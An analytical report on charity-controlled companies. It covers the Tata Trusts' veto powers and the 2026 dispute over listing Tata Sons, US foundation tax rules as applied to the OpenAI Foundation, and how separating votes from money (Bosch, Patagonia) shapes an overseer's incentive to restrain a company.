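Tata Sons is a holding company with controlling stakes in businesses such as Tata Steel, Tata Motors and the software company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). According to the Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors* (2021), charitable trusts hold about 66 percent of Tata Sons, and the operating companies hold 12.87 percent. The largest outside investor, with 18.37 percent, is the Shapoorji Pallonji (SP) Group, the Mistry family's business. Fourteen trusts share the charities' holding. Mint's *Noel, three SDTT trustees slam Venu, Vijay over listing 'epiphanies'* reports that the biggest, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, has 27.98 percent of Tata Sons.

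TCS and the other companies pay dividends to Tata Sons, which invests part of the money and pays the rest to its shareholders, including the trusts. The trusts spend their share on health, education, livelihoods and the arts. Most of Tata Sons' dividend income comes from TCS, so the grants depend heavily on one software company even though the group owns many businesses.

Only a little of the group's wealth has reached the trusts as dividends. The Supreme Court of India put the SP Group's stake at about 584 billion rupees in March 2016, roughly $9 billion at the time. It also noted a claim that the SP Group had received 8.7 billion rupees in dividends between 1991 and 2016. If the trusts owned 66 percent throughout and the SP Group 18.37 percent, the trusts collected about 31 billion rupees over those 25 years, or 1.25 billion a year. That total was 1.5 percent of what their stake was worth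 at the 2016 price, about 2.1 trillion rupees.

Tata Sons has probably paid more since then, but the old figures show how much a holding company can keep. The trusts' public disputes have been about control rather than the size of the dividend. Control still affects the dividend, because the Tata Sons board decides how much money goes into new ventures instead of to shareholders.

Indian tax law also limits the trusts' investments. A charity generally loses its tax exemption if it invests in the shares of private-sector companies, unless the shares have been part of its permanent capital since before a cutoff date. This exception protects the Tata Trusts' old holdings but not new purchases. If Tata Sons issued new shares in a listing, a trust that relies on the tax exemption might be unable to buy enough of them to maintain its percentage stake. Several of the trusts gave up their tax registration,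 which freed them from the investment limits but exposed their income to tax.

### The trusts' veto

The Tata Trusts' special powers over Tata Sons come from the company's articles of association, its internal rulebook. These powers belong mainly to the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, which must act jointly. Votes at Tata Sons shareholders' meetings are proportional to ownership, so the trusts' shares carry no extra votes, unlike those of the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

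| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 86 | A shareholders' meeting needs a representative of the two main trusts to be valid |
| 104B | The two trusts nominate one-third of the directors and can replace them |
| 121 | A board decision needs the votes of a majority of the trusts' nominees present |
| 121A | The board itself must decide on strategy, large debts, share issues and anything affecting the trusts' shareholding |

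The rights in Articles 86 and 104B last as long as the Tata Trusts together own at least 40 percent of the ordinary shares. If the two main trusts disagree, a majority of their combined trustees decides.

Article 121 gives the trusts' nominees a veto over everything the board decides by majority vote. The OpenAI Foundation instead appoints all the company's directors, and doesn't need a separate group of them to agree to each decision.

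### The removal of Cyrus Mistry

The main test of the trusts' rights came after the board of Tata Sons removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, on 24 October 2016 and brought back his predecessor, Ratan Tata, as interim chairman. Mistry's family owns the SP Group. A committee of the trusts' nominees had chosen him to succeed Tata, who had led the Tata group for 21 years.

Two SP Group companies sued, claiming that Ratan Tata and the trustees controlled the directors like puppets and had used the articles to oppress the minority. In December 2019 an appeals tribunal reinstated Mistry and ordered Ratan Tata and the trusts' nominees to stop settling board decisions in advance.

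The Supreme Court of India overturned the whole ruling in March 2021. It reasoned that an owner with 66 percent of the votes could have filled the entire board with its own people, so a third of the seats and a veto were limited rights. It also saw nothing wrong with an institution deciding its position before a meeting.

The SP Group argued that directors must serve the company, whoever nominated them. The Court answered that a charity's nominees also owe a duty to the charity's beneficiaries, and that their role requires "pure, unadulterated public interest." *Supreme Court on Directors' Duties in the Tata/Mistry Case* (Umakanth Varottil, 2021) critiques how the Court handled this question.

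The Court expected few conflicts between these duties. It considered profit central to any business and thought that a majority owner's interests need not clash with the minority's unless somebody was diverting money. That is reasonable if everyone wants the company to prosper, but it doesn't help when a charity wants its company to give up profit to protect the public. The Court did not have to decide whether the trusts' nominees could use their veto for that purpose.

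### Why the central bank ordered a listing

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises Tata Sons as a core investment company, a type of financial company that mainly owns shares in companies in its own group. In September 2022 the RBI placed Tata Sons in the "upper layer" of non-bank financial companies. Companies in that layer face stricter rules and must list their shares within three years, so Tata Sons had until 30 September 2025 to list.

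Tata Sons tried to leave the system by repaying its debts and applying in March 2024 to surrender its registration, but the deadline passed while the application was pending. In June 2026 the RBI replaced its scoring method for the upper layer with a threshold of 1 trillion rupees in assets. Tata Sons had about 2.01 trillion, according to Business Standard's *RBI defends mandatory listing of upper-layer NBFCs amid Tata Sons row*. The RBI rejected the application on 11 September 2026 and repeated in November that the company must list.

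The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said that listing improves a company's management and financial strength, though he admitted that no rule can prevent every failure (ETV Bharat's *Tata Sons Row* (2026)). The corporate lawyer Nitin Potdar had earlier argued that transparency doesn't require a listing, because the RBI can already demand any financial information it wants. He also pointed out that upper-layer companies under government control don't have to list, according to Business Today's *Tata Sons listing row*. His second point is strong, because state ownership doesn't make a company's finances any more transparent. But it supports changing the rule, and Tata Sons still has to comply with the current one.

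The SP Group wants a listing because it needs cash. It had more than 360 billion rupees of debt in March 2025, and it can't easily sell its unlisted Tata Sons shares. Shapoor Mistry, the group's chairman and Cyrus's older brother, wrote to Prime Minister Narendra Modi in October 2025 that the trusts were holding Tata Sons "hostage for power and personal interest." The newspaper Mint obtained the letter through a freedom of information request, according to Hindustan Times' *Shapoor Mistry pressed PM Modi twice for Tata Sons listing, RTI reveals*.

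The SP Group could also get cash without a listing. In September 2026 Noel Tata, Ratan's half-brother and the chairman of the Tata Trusts, proposed selling some of the group's shares for at least 250 billion rupees, enough to repay more than two-thirds of the reported debt. On 30 November the board unanimously agreed to arrange a cash exit for the SP Group, according to Khaleej Times' *Tata Sons board clears IPO roadmap ahead of December 11 RBI deadline* (2026).

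### What would the trusts lose?

The trusts could keep their majority after a listing. If the SP Group sold all its existing shares to the public, the trusts would still own 66 percent and receive the same fraction of every dividend. If Tata Sons issued new shares instead, the trusts would keep more than half of the company until the new shares made up 24 percent of the enlarged total. They would stay above the 40 percent threshold in the articles until the new shares reached 39 percent.

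A listing would make the trusts' special rights less secure. Indian securities rules require a listed company's shareholders to approve such rights regularly, so other investors could get a say over the veto. At least a third of a listed company's directors must also be independent. The trusts could still elect most of the board with their 66 percent, but they would have to explain their decisions to many more investors.

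The effect on the trusts' income depends mainly on dividend policy. Outside investors might press Tata Sons to pay out more of its profits, which would increase that income. These investors might also resist spending on businesses the trusts value for reasons other than profit. Issuing new shares would reduce the trusts' portion of each dividend, but the money raised could eventually increase the total dividend.

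Venu Srinivasan and Vijay Singh, the trusts' two vice-chairmen, support a listing. In a November letter to a fellow trustee, they wrote that they had seen "no evidence" that it threatened the trusts' existence, and they pointed out that other companies under foundation control are listed (Asianet Newsable's *Tata Trusts Trustees Clash Over Potential Tata Sons Market Listing Plan*). They are probably right that the trusts would survive a listing. The comparison is less helpful for judging whether the trusts would keep control, because some foundations, such as Novo Nordisk's, have extra votes that let them control a listed company while owning a small part of it. The Tata Trusts would have to keep a large part of Tata Sons to retain control.

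Noel Tata fears that a listing would damage the "Tata way" of working. The trusts proposed that Tata Sons merge with two subsidiaries, an engineering consultancy and an electronics business, so that it would count as an operating company and be exempt from the rule. The board rejected this plan in November as unworkable. Tata Sons' chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, argued that it would turn a parent company into an operating firm, and the board thought this could weaken the company's ability to fund the rest of the group.

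### How the trustees split

Noel Tata became chairman of the trusts in October 2024, two days after Ratan Tata died. At first the trustees agreed on the main questions. On 28 July 2025 they resolved unanimously that Tata Sons should stay unlisted and that Chandrasekaran should have a third five-year term as its chairman.

The split became public that September, when four trustees voted against renewing Singh's term as a nominee on the Tata Sons board. *Tatas' troubled trusts* (Mookerji, 2026) calls this the first time the trustees had voted to remove one of their own from that position. It left the trusts with two nominees, Noel Tata and Srinivasan, instead of three. In October a majority voted one of the four, Mehli Mistry, out of the main trusts. Noel Tata's son Neville joined the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust in November.

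A change in state law made further conflict likely. A 2025 ordinance in Maharashtra, where the trusts are based, requires trustees to agree unanimously on every appointment and reappointment, according to Business Today's *Trust Gap Widens*. Any trustee can therefore block a colleague's reappointment. Srinivasan left one of the smaller education trusts after Noel Tata didn't support his reappointment. Srinivasan and Singh complained about the trusts to the state's charity commissioner.

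In April 2026 the two vice-chairmen told the press that they now favored a listing. In October, Noel Tata, Neville and two other trustees of the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust accused them of having had an "epiphany" and of breaching their duties by going to the media instead of to their colleagues. One of the four, the lawyer Darius Khambata, had left the trusts by mid-November. He then accused the vice-chairmen of following trustees' resolutions selectively, according to *Khambata Accuses Tata Trusts V-Cs of 'Volte Face' on Tata Sons Listing* (Malik, 2026).

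Each side had dropped one half of the July 2025 resolution. The vice-chairmen gave up their opposition to a listing, and Noel Tata later voted against Chandrasekaran's new term. But Noel Tata changed his position partly because Chandrasekaran had told the board in August 2026 that he would not seek another term, and six of the trusts had accepted that decision before Chandrasekaran changed his mind.

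### Can one nominee block the board?

The dispute reached the Tata Sons board on 17 September 2026. Four directors, including Srinivasan, voted to reappoint Chandrasekaran, Noel Tata voted against, and Chandrasekaran abstained. Article 121 requires a majority of the trusts' nominees, and only one of the two nominees had agreed. Harish Manwani, who chaired that part of the meeting, used a casting vote, an extra vote for breaking ties, and declared the resolution passed.

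The Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the smaller RD Tata Trust asked the Bombay High Court to declare the resolution void. Joshi (2026) reports in *What Tata Trusts' suits in Bombay High Court say* that they also claimed 650 million rupees in damages. The trusts argue that one vote out of two is not a majority, and that a casting vote can only break a tie on the whole board, which had voted four to one.

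Harish Salve, counsel for Tata Sons, replied that the trusts were trying to turn a majority rule into a unanimity rule. He said they had created the deadlock themselves by nominating only two directors, according to Hindustan Times' *Bombay High Court allows Tata Sons meet*. The trusts had already argued in their suits that Tata Sons itself had defended their nominees' veto in the Mistry case, Hindustan Times' *Bombay HC refuses to stall Tata Sons board meet* reported.

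The trusts have the better reading of Article 121. It requires the agreement of "a majority" of the nominees and mentions the casting vote separately, for "an equality of votes" at the board meeting. Salve's practical point is also weaker than it sounds, because reports of the September vote name six directors, and one-third of a board that size is two nominees. The trusts would have needed a board of nine to nominate a third under Article 104B.

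Singh's removal in 2025 helped create the deadlock. If he had stayed on the board and voted with Srinivasan, Noel Tata would have lost two to one among the nominees, and no casting vote would have been needed. Khambata, who opposes a listing, had voted to remove Singh, while Noel Tata had voted to keep him.

The High Court refused on 27 November to stop the next board meeting, but it made any decisions there subject to its final ruling. Three days later, Chandrasekaran used a casting vote to approve a plan to list Tata Sons, again over Noel Tata's objection. The next hearing is due in January 2027. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision upheld the veto but didn't address what happens when the nominees disagree. Legitpro Law's *Affirmative Vote v. Casting Vote* (2026) describes that question as still open.

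The trusts could also fight a listing at a shareholders' meeting. Tata Sons is a private company whose articles forbid it to offer shares to the public, and under Indian law, changing the articles requires three-quarters of the votes cast. The Sir Dorabji Tata Trust could probably block the change alone with its 28 percent, but Tata Sons would then be defying the central bank.

Business Standard's *Bombay HC refuses to halt Tata Sons board meet* reports that the two main trusts would also have to agree on a joint representative, and that an order by the charity commissioner had already stalled their joint representation at the company's annual meeting. A vote among all their trustees could be close. The Sir Ratan Tata Trust had six trustees in May, and three of them, Srinivasan, Singh and Noel Tata's half-brother Jimmy, support a listing. Free Press Journal's *Tata Trusts To Meet Today Amid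 Tata Sons IPO Row* (2026) reported Jimmy's position in November.

The OpenAI Foundation could face a similar problem if its directors disagreed about restraining the company. The Tata articles at least specify who decides when the two main trusts disagree, but they don't clearly settle disagreements between the trusts' nominees.

### Living on dividends or on the share price

A charity that lives on dividends cares about different losses from one that depends on the value of its shares. Suppose a company earns the same profit every year and pays all of it out, and investors require a 10 percent return. If a safety delay reduces one year's profit by a tenth, a dividend-dependent charity's income also falls by a tenth that year, but the shares lose only about 1 percent of their value. If a delay instead reduces profits by a tenth from the eleventh year on, dividends don't change for a decade,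 but the shares immediately lose about 4 percent of their value.

A charity that depends on dividends therefore has more reason to avoid short interruptions, while one that depends on the company's valuation has more reason to worry about anything that makes investors doubt the company's distant future. The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case of the latter, because nearly all of OpenAI's value depends on earnings many years away. A brief pause at OpenAI would not reduce the Foundation's income, but rumors of a lasting setback could reduce the value of its stake by billions of dollars.

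Tata Sons keeps money in reserve, so it could maintain its own dividend for a while if TCS had a bad year. It also receives income from many other companies, which further reduces the pressure from dividends. Shapoor Mistry blamed the delay in listing Tata Sons for a fall of nearly 30 percent in TCS's share price over two years, but such a fall doesn't reduce the trusts' grants unless TCS also cuts its dividend.

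A majority owner could find restraint more expensive than a minority owner would, even though it has more votes to impose it. For every billion dollars of value that Tata Sons gave up to protect the public, the trusts would lose about $660 million because they own two-thirds of the company, compared with about $220 million for the OpenAI Foundation if OpenAI gave up the same amount.

The trusts can oppose a listing without endangering their grants, which don't depend on selling shares. Their opposition is some evidence that a charity with a regular income will put control ahead of a market price, although Srinivasan and Singh suspect that the listing's opponents mainly want to keep power for themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, which has no such income, has more reason to welcome OpenAI's planned listing.

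## Which US rules limit charities that own companies, and do they bind the OpenAI Foundation?

Federal tax law generally stops an American private foundation from controlling a large company, but this doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a public charity. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Congress limits how much of a business it can own, taxes its reckless investments and requires it to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. None of these rules applies to public charities, partly because lawmakers expected their many donors to monitor them. The OpenAI Foundation receives hardly any donations. The main rule on its investments is a state-law duty to diversify unless it has a good reason not to.

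### What Congress wanted to stop

In 1965 the US Treasury sent the Senate Finance Committee a report on private foundations, some of which served a business more than they served charity. An owner could give his company's shares to a foundation he ran, deduct their value from his taxable income immediately and keep control of the company. If the company then paid little or no dividend, charities could wait many years for any benefit. The Treasury also argued that foundation-owned businesses competed unfairly, and that running them distracted foundation directors from charitable work.

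Some of these complaints apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because its shares pay no dividends and most of its directors also oversee the company. The tax complaint doesn't apply, since no family took a tax deduction for giving it the shares.

Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Some foundations then owned almost all of a company, so the law gave existing owners 10 to 20 years before the new limit applied to them. Foundations that, together with their insiders, held more than 95 percent of a company's voting stock got the full 20 years.

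### How the 20 percent limit works

Section 4943 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code taxes a private foundation's "excess business holdings." A foundation may hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage its insiders hold. Insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons, include the foundation's managers, its major donors and their families. A foundation that holds no more than 2 percent of a company's voting stock and no more than 2 percent of its value doesn't owe the tax, however much its insiders own.

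The limit rises to 35 percent for the foundation and its insiders combined if an outsider has effective control of the company. The test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) is "the reality of control", not its legal form. In an example from an older IRS training text, a foundation holds 15 percent of a company, the foundation's insiders hold 20 percent, and many unconnected people hold the other 65 percent. No outsider controls that company, so the 20 percent limit applies. The insiders' shares already reach that limit, so all of the foundation's shares are excess.

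The foundation owes 10 percent of the value of its excess holdings each year. If it still has them when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) formally demands that tax, it owes another 200 percent, which is meant to force a sale. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the agency can cancel the 10 percent tax if the foundation had reasonable cause and sold in time, and it cancels the 200 percent tax if the foundation gets rid of the excess during a correction period.

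Suppose a private foundation holds 26 percent of a $500 billion company that has one class of stock, with one vote per share.

| Insiders hold | Does an outsider control the company? | Foundation may hold | Excess | Yearly 10% tax | 200% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 20% | $30 billion | $3 billion | $60 billion |
| 2% | No | 18% | $40 billion | $4 billion | $80 billion |
| 2% | Yes | 33% | none | none | none |
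| 10% | Yes | 10% | $80 billion | $8 billion | $160 billion |

In the last row, the foundation and its insiders together hold 36 percent, so they lose the benefit of the higher limit.

A foundation that receives shares as a gift has five years to dispose of the excess. The IRS can allow five more for an unusually large and complex gift if the foundation has tried hard to sell but could have done so only well below market value. The foundation must also show the state's attorney general its plan for selling.

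The limit helps explain why charities rarely control large American companies. In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), critics said OpenAI would be the first charity of its tax-exempt type to take a company it controls public. Hershey's trust already controls a listed company, but that company went public in the 1920s, long before the present tax code.

### Votes rather than wealth

The 26 percent example is a poor guide to OpenAI, because the regulations measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. In one example in the regulations, a foundation owns a fifth of a class of shares that elects three of a company's eight directors. That foundation holds 7.5 percent of the voting stock (a fifth of three-eighths), whatever its shares are worth.

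By this measure, the OpenAI Foundation probably holds nearly all the voting stock because of its Class N stock, although it owns only about 22 percent of the company. If it were a private foundation, it would exceed the limit by about 80 percentage points.

If the OpenAI Foundation were classed as a private foundation, it could probably keep its ordinary shares. A private foundation may own any amount of nonvoting stock as long as its insiders hold no more than 20 percent of the votes, and shares that can't elect directors probably count as nonvoting. Federal regulations also exclude warrants, because they are not yet shares. The Foundation would therefore have to give up control but could probably keep a stake worth about $275 billion. It would depend on OpenAI's valuation as much as it does now, but could no longer order a delay.

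The Foundation would have one strong argument that the limit doesn't apply to it. The rules exempt a "functionally related" business, roughly one whose work itself advances the charity's purpose. Under *Title 26* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the charity's need for money and its use of the profits don't count in deciding whether a business qualifies.

Taylor has written that the company and the Foundation have the same mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 also lists the company's work among the charity's achievements, including research on the video generator Sora and the free release of the model o1-mini. The argument that the company's work is charitable is plausible for safety research and free products, but weaker for selling software to businesses, which many companies do without claiming to be charitable.

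To make this argument, the Foundation would have to say that the company's work is part of the Foundation's charitable activity, not just a source of money for grants. It could then hardly object to a safety delay by arguing that the delay would reduce grants.

### The exception for Newman's Own

Congress added an exception in February 2018 for businesses that give all their profits to charity. It wrote the exception for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation when he died in 2008. A foundation has at most ten years to dispose of such a gift, and the Newman foundation's time was about to run out.

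The table applies the main conditions in the U.S. Code to OpenAI, supposing that the Foundation were a private foundation.

| Condition | Would OpenAI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The foundation holds all the voting stock | Possibly, through Class N |
| It did not buy any of its ownership interest | Unclear, because it exchanged earlier claims for its shares |
| The company pays it an amount equal to all net operating income within 120 days of the end of the year | Not once the company is profitable |
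| No major donor or close relative of one works for the company or helps run it | Unclear |
| Most of the foundation's directors are not directors or officers of the company | No, because nine of 11 are company directors |

The company could keep a reasonable reserve for its business needs, which in OpenAI's case are huge. But it would have to give the rest of its income to the Foundation, leaving nothing for the investors who own most of the company.

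The condition on donors could also be a problem. OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement named Sam Altman and Greg Brockman among its donors. If either gave enough to count as a substantial contributor, he would have to leave the company.

Congress allowed a private foundation to own an entire business only if most of the foundation's directors were independent of that business. To meet that condition, the OpenAI Foundation would need six of its 11 directors to be people who are not on the company's board, and it has two. This overlap between the boards would be the easiest problem for OpenAI to fix.

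### Risky investments and the 5 percent payout

Section 4944 taxes private foundations on investments that jeopardize their charitable purposes. The foundation owes 10 percent of the amount invested for each year, and another 25 percent if it doesn't get out of the investment in time. A manager who knowingly took part also owes tax, with the initial tax capped at $10,000 per investment.

Under the regulations, managers must use ordinary business care and prudence when they make an investment. Each investment is judged in light of the whole portfolio, so putting nearly everything into one company would be hard to defend. Certain purchases, including warrants, require close scrutiny. But an investment that was prudent when made doesn't become taxable because it later loses value, and the tax generally doesn't cover assets that a foundation receives as a gift.

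Section 4944 would therefore do little about a charity that keeps shares it already has. The OpenAI Foundation's case would depend on the recapitalization, in which it gave up earlier claims in exchange for its shares and warrant. If that exchange counted as a $26.8 billion investment in the warrant, the first tax would be about $2.7 billion a year. If the Foundation later borrowed money to exercise the warrant, that would clearly be a new investment.

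The law exempts "program-related" investments, such as a low-interest loan to a clinic. Their main purpose must be charitable, and producing income or gains can't be a significant purpose. The Class N stock would probably qualify, because the Foundation holds it for control. The ordinary shares probably wouldn't, since OpenAI has said repeatedly that their rising value will pay for philanthropy.

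Under the payout rule in Section 4942, a private foundation that mainly makes grants must distribute about 5 percent of the value of its investment assets by the end of the following year. If it falls short, it owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, and then 100 percent if it still doesn't distribute the money. Based on the year-end figures reported by EconoTimes, 5 percent of the Foundation's equity is $7 billion, about 170 times its grants for 2025. Including its rights to further shares raises the figure to about $8.4 billion.

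The Foundation could meet such a payout rule by giving shares to other charities or selling them. If it disposed of 5 percent of its remaining shares each year, it would have about 40 percent fewer after a decade. The payout rule would therefore reduce its dependence on the company more than the 20 percent limit would.

But the functionally related argument could apply to this rule too, because the regulations exclude a foundation's interest in such a business from the 5 percent calculation. Critics who compare the Foundation's grants with a 5 percent payout assume that its shares are an ordinary investment. That is reasonable for the ordinary shares, but OpenAI would surely contest it.

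### Why the Foundation counts as a public charity

OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue the mission. Aprill concluded that the nonprofit still qualified as a public charity after the recapitalization.

A charity reports which class it belongs to on Schedule A of its annual tax return. In 2024 the Foundation filled in the part for charities that receive much of their support from the public or the government and left blank the part for those that rely heavily on fees. Its status therefore almost certainly rests on section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code, which covers publicly supported charities.

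The test compares two sums over five years:

Public support percentage = public support / total support

A charity passes the public support test if at least one-third of its total support is public support. If the share is between 10 percent and one-third, it can still pass if other facts, such as a board that represents the community, show that it is a public organization. Public support consists mainly of gifts. An ordinary donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of total support, but gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. Total support also includes interest, dividends and rents, but not gains from selling shares.

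From 2020 to 2024, OpenAI reported $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in interest and similar income. Gifts made up 86.75 percent of the $8.87 million total, far above the threshold. Almost all the gifts arrived in 2020 and 2023.

The nonprofit subtracted nothing for large donors, so either no ordinary donor gave more than about $177,000 over the five years, or the larger gifts came from governments or other public charities. Without larger gifts, it would have taken at least 44 ordinary donors to reach the total, so larger gifts from other charities are a likely explanation.

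The Foundation passes the public support test because the test measures income rather than wealth. The gifts it received over five years equal about 0.005 percent of the equity it held at the end of 2025. Donors who give so little have no real power over it, so the usual reason for trusting a public charity hardly applies. But private foundation status would be a poor remedy, because the 20 percent limit on business holdings could force the Foundation to give up the control that its critics want it to use.

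### Could dividends or share sales change its class?

Dividends could easily change the Foundation's class. Selling shares would not do so directly, but interest on the proceeds could. The next table shows the estimated support percentage for 2022 to 2026 under different assumptions. The estimates use reported figures for 2022 to 2024 and assume no other gifts or investment income in 2025 and 2026.

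| What happens in 2025 or 2026 | Public support percentage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| The Foundation sells $300 million of shares and gives the money away at once | 82% |
| It sells $1 billion of shares and earns 4% interest on the proceeds for a year | 11% |
| It receives a $100 million dividend | 5% |
| The company donates $300 million to it | 4% |

A $100 million dividend would make the Foundation fail even the 10 percent test, though it would be less than 0.04 percent of the stake's value. The source of the cash for the Foundation's recent grants therefore matters. A large donation from the company would have a similar effect, because the 2 percent cap would exclude most of it from public support. A charity can leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation, but that exception is meant for unexpected gifts from outsiders, not money from a company the charity controls.

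Schedule A lets a charity qualify on either the current year's percentage or the previous year's, so the Foundation's 2024 result also covers 2025. For 2026, it must pass on either its 2025 or its 2026 figures. Published reports on its 2025 return don't include the new percentage. The $5 million it received in 2023 will drop out of the calculation in 2028. After that, it will need new gifts even if its investment income is small.

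The one-third test gives the Foundation a reason not to diversify. Its OpenAI shares pay no dividends, so they don't affect the percentage, but the bonds a cautious charity might buy instead pay interest, which would lower it. If the Foundation held $1 billion in bonds paying 4 percent, it would need about $20 million a year in public support to pass, which is achievable. It could also buy other shares that pay no dividends, since gains on them don't count. The problem would be much larger if it sold $25 billion of shares to fund its whole pledge and held the proceeds for several years.

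### The duty to diversify

The Foundation's duty to diversify comes from state law. In 2006 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA). Delaware, California and every other state except Pennsylvania have adopted a version. Under the model act, a charity must diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, the fund's purposes are better served without diversification. A charity that receives property must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep it.

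Unlike section 4944, the act covers decisions to keep an asset as well as decisions to buy one. It excludes assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose and not as an investment. This exclusion probably covers the Class N stock but not the ordinary shares, since the Foundation doesn't need those shares to appoint the company's directors.

The best reason for not having diversified so far is that the shares aren't publicly traded. A hurried private sale of a large block could fetch a poor price, and a prudent board could wait for the listing planned for 2027. But smaller private sales were probably possible, so this reason doesn't justify selling nothing. It will be much weaker once the shares are publicly traded.

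A board could also argue that the ordinary shares make the directors it appoints harder to remove. If the Foundation sold half its stake, removing a director would require the votes of about 75 percent of the other shares, down from about 85 percent. That may justify keeping some of the shares, but hardly all of them. Confidence that the price will rise is an even weaker reason, because the owner of any concentrated holding could give it.

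UPMIFA also requires a charity to consider whether an asset has a special relationship to the charity's purposes. Founders' families often cite this factor to defend keeping shares in the family business. For the OpenAI Foundation, the same factor could support selling, because the shares can give the foundation a financial interest that conflicts with its mission.

The act sets no percentage or deadline and imposes no tax. A board has wide freedom if it considers the question carefully and records its reasons. The OpenAI Foundation does not appear to have published a decision of this kind. The attorneys general, who already supervise the restructuring agreements, are the act's main enforcers.

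Legal scholars raised the problem of oversight well before the recapitalization. In *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) criticized press coverage of Altman's brief removal in 2023 for focusing on him even though OpenAI was a group of entities built to serve a charity's legal purposes. Their summary of the article, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warned that the business could put profit ahead of those purposes and called it imperative that "some government authority remain alert."

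The IRS can still act if the Foundation stops operating for charitable purposes or enriches its insiders. But no specific federal tax penalizes a public charity for keeping nearly all its assets in one company, so Delaware and California must decide how to handle that.

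## Can control of a company be separated from a financial interest in it?

A company can separate control from financial interest by giving voting shares to one body and shares that earn money to another. Bosch, the German engineering group, has done this since the 1960s. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with a trust in place that elects directors but has no financial interest in the company. The OpenAI Foundation has both control and a financial interest, but through different kinds of share, so it could probably sell its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors. Separation removes one reason for the people with the votes to put profit ahead of safety, but it doesn't give them a reason to act.

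### What a stake does to an overseer

Legal scholars have usually wanted shareholders' voting power to match their financial interest. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1983 that shareholders should have the votes because they gain or lose from the company's decisions. In 2006 Henry Hu and Bernard Black warned about "empty voting", in which an investor has votes but no matching financial interest. In their main example, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which the drugmaker Mylan had agreed to buy. Perry then acquired 9.9 percent of Mylan's votes and hedged away the risk of owning Mylan shares, so it stood to gain if Mylan paid too much for King.

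These arguments assume that voters should try to maximize profit. An overseer whose job is to protect the public has a different problem. Suppose it can order a delay that costs a fraction L of the company's value V and lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by d. Let H be the harm the accident would do to the public, a the weight the overseer gives to that harm, s its share of the company's value, and c the trouble it would bring on itself by fighting the managers. Roughly, it orders the delay if

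a × d × H + s × d × V > s × L × V + c

The stake appears on both sides of the condition because an owner wants to prevent the company's ruin but also pays for part of the delay. If d is smaller than L, the stake discourages delay overall. With no stake, the condition becomes a × d × H > c. An overseer that cares about the public will order more delays, perhaps too many if it forgets what users lose by waiting, while one that doesn't care will order none, because even a little trouble will deter it.

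The stake matters most when a board cares about the public only a little. In the earlier example, a delay costs 5 percent of OpenAI's value and reduces the risk of an accident that would kill a million people, with each death valued at $10 million. If the Foundation gives that harm its full weight and ignores the trouble of a fight, the delay must reduce the risk by only 0.13 percentage points to be justified. If it gives the harm 1 percent of its full weight, the delay must reduce the risk by about 3.7 points. Without the stake, any reduction would be enough in both cases.

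| Arrangement | Examples | Effect on the body concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and money | Hershey Trust, Novo Nordisk Foundation, OpenAI Foundation | It has a reason to watch the company but pays part of the cost of restraint |
| Votes without money | Bosch's trust company, Patagonia Purpose Trust, Anthropic's trust | Restraint costs it nothing, and neither does neglect |
| Money without votes | Bosch's charity, Patagonia's nonprofit, Anthropic's fund | It wants the company to prosper but can't direct it |

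Hershey and Novo Nordisk give their charities extra votes per share, which lets each charity control the company while owning less than a third of its capital. This arrangement reduces the charity's financial interest but does not remove it.

### Bosch and Patagonia

The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94 percent of Bosch's capital but has no votes. A separate trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93 percent of the votes and almost none of the capital. The founder's family holds most of the remaining capital and votes.

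Robert Bosch, who died in 1942, wanted the company to stay independent and its profits to support public causes. In 1964 his heirs transferred most of their shares to the charity, and the votes went to the trust company. People with industrial experience could then oversee the business while the charity concentrated on its grants. The arrangement has kept Bosch independent for six decades, and its sales are now about €90 billion a year. But the charity's income depends on the dividend that the company's managers and the trust company decide to pay.

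Bosch's part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal is less encouraging for public safety. Bosch supplied engine-control units and software for diesel cars rigged to pass pollution tests. In 2017 it agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle American civil claims without admitting wrongdoing, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. The trust company's members had almost no financial stake in diesel sales, yet the oversight still failed. They may have known nothing about the software, but some of them also came from Bosch's own management, so they were hardly outsiders.

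Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, made a similar split in September 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2 percent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the nonvoting stock, the other 98 percent, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on climate change and conservation. Chouinard feared that a buyer or stock market investors would abandon the company's environmental commitments. The trust exists to protect those commitments, and as a purpose trust it has no beneficiaries who could demand a sale.

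Patagonia was worth about $3 billion and expected to pass on roughly $100 million a year in profit it didn't need for the business. Holdfast had given away more than $70 million by early 2024. It is a type of nonprofit that can spend heavily on politics and isn't subject to the 20 percent limit on private foundations' business holdings.

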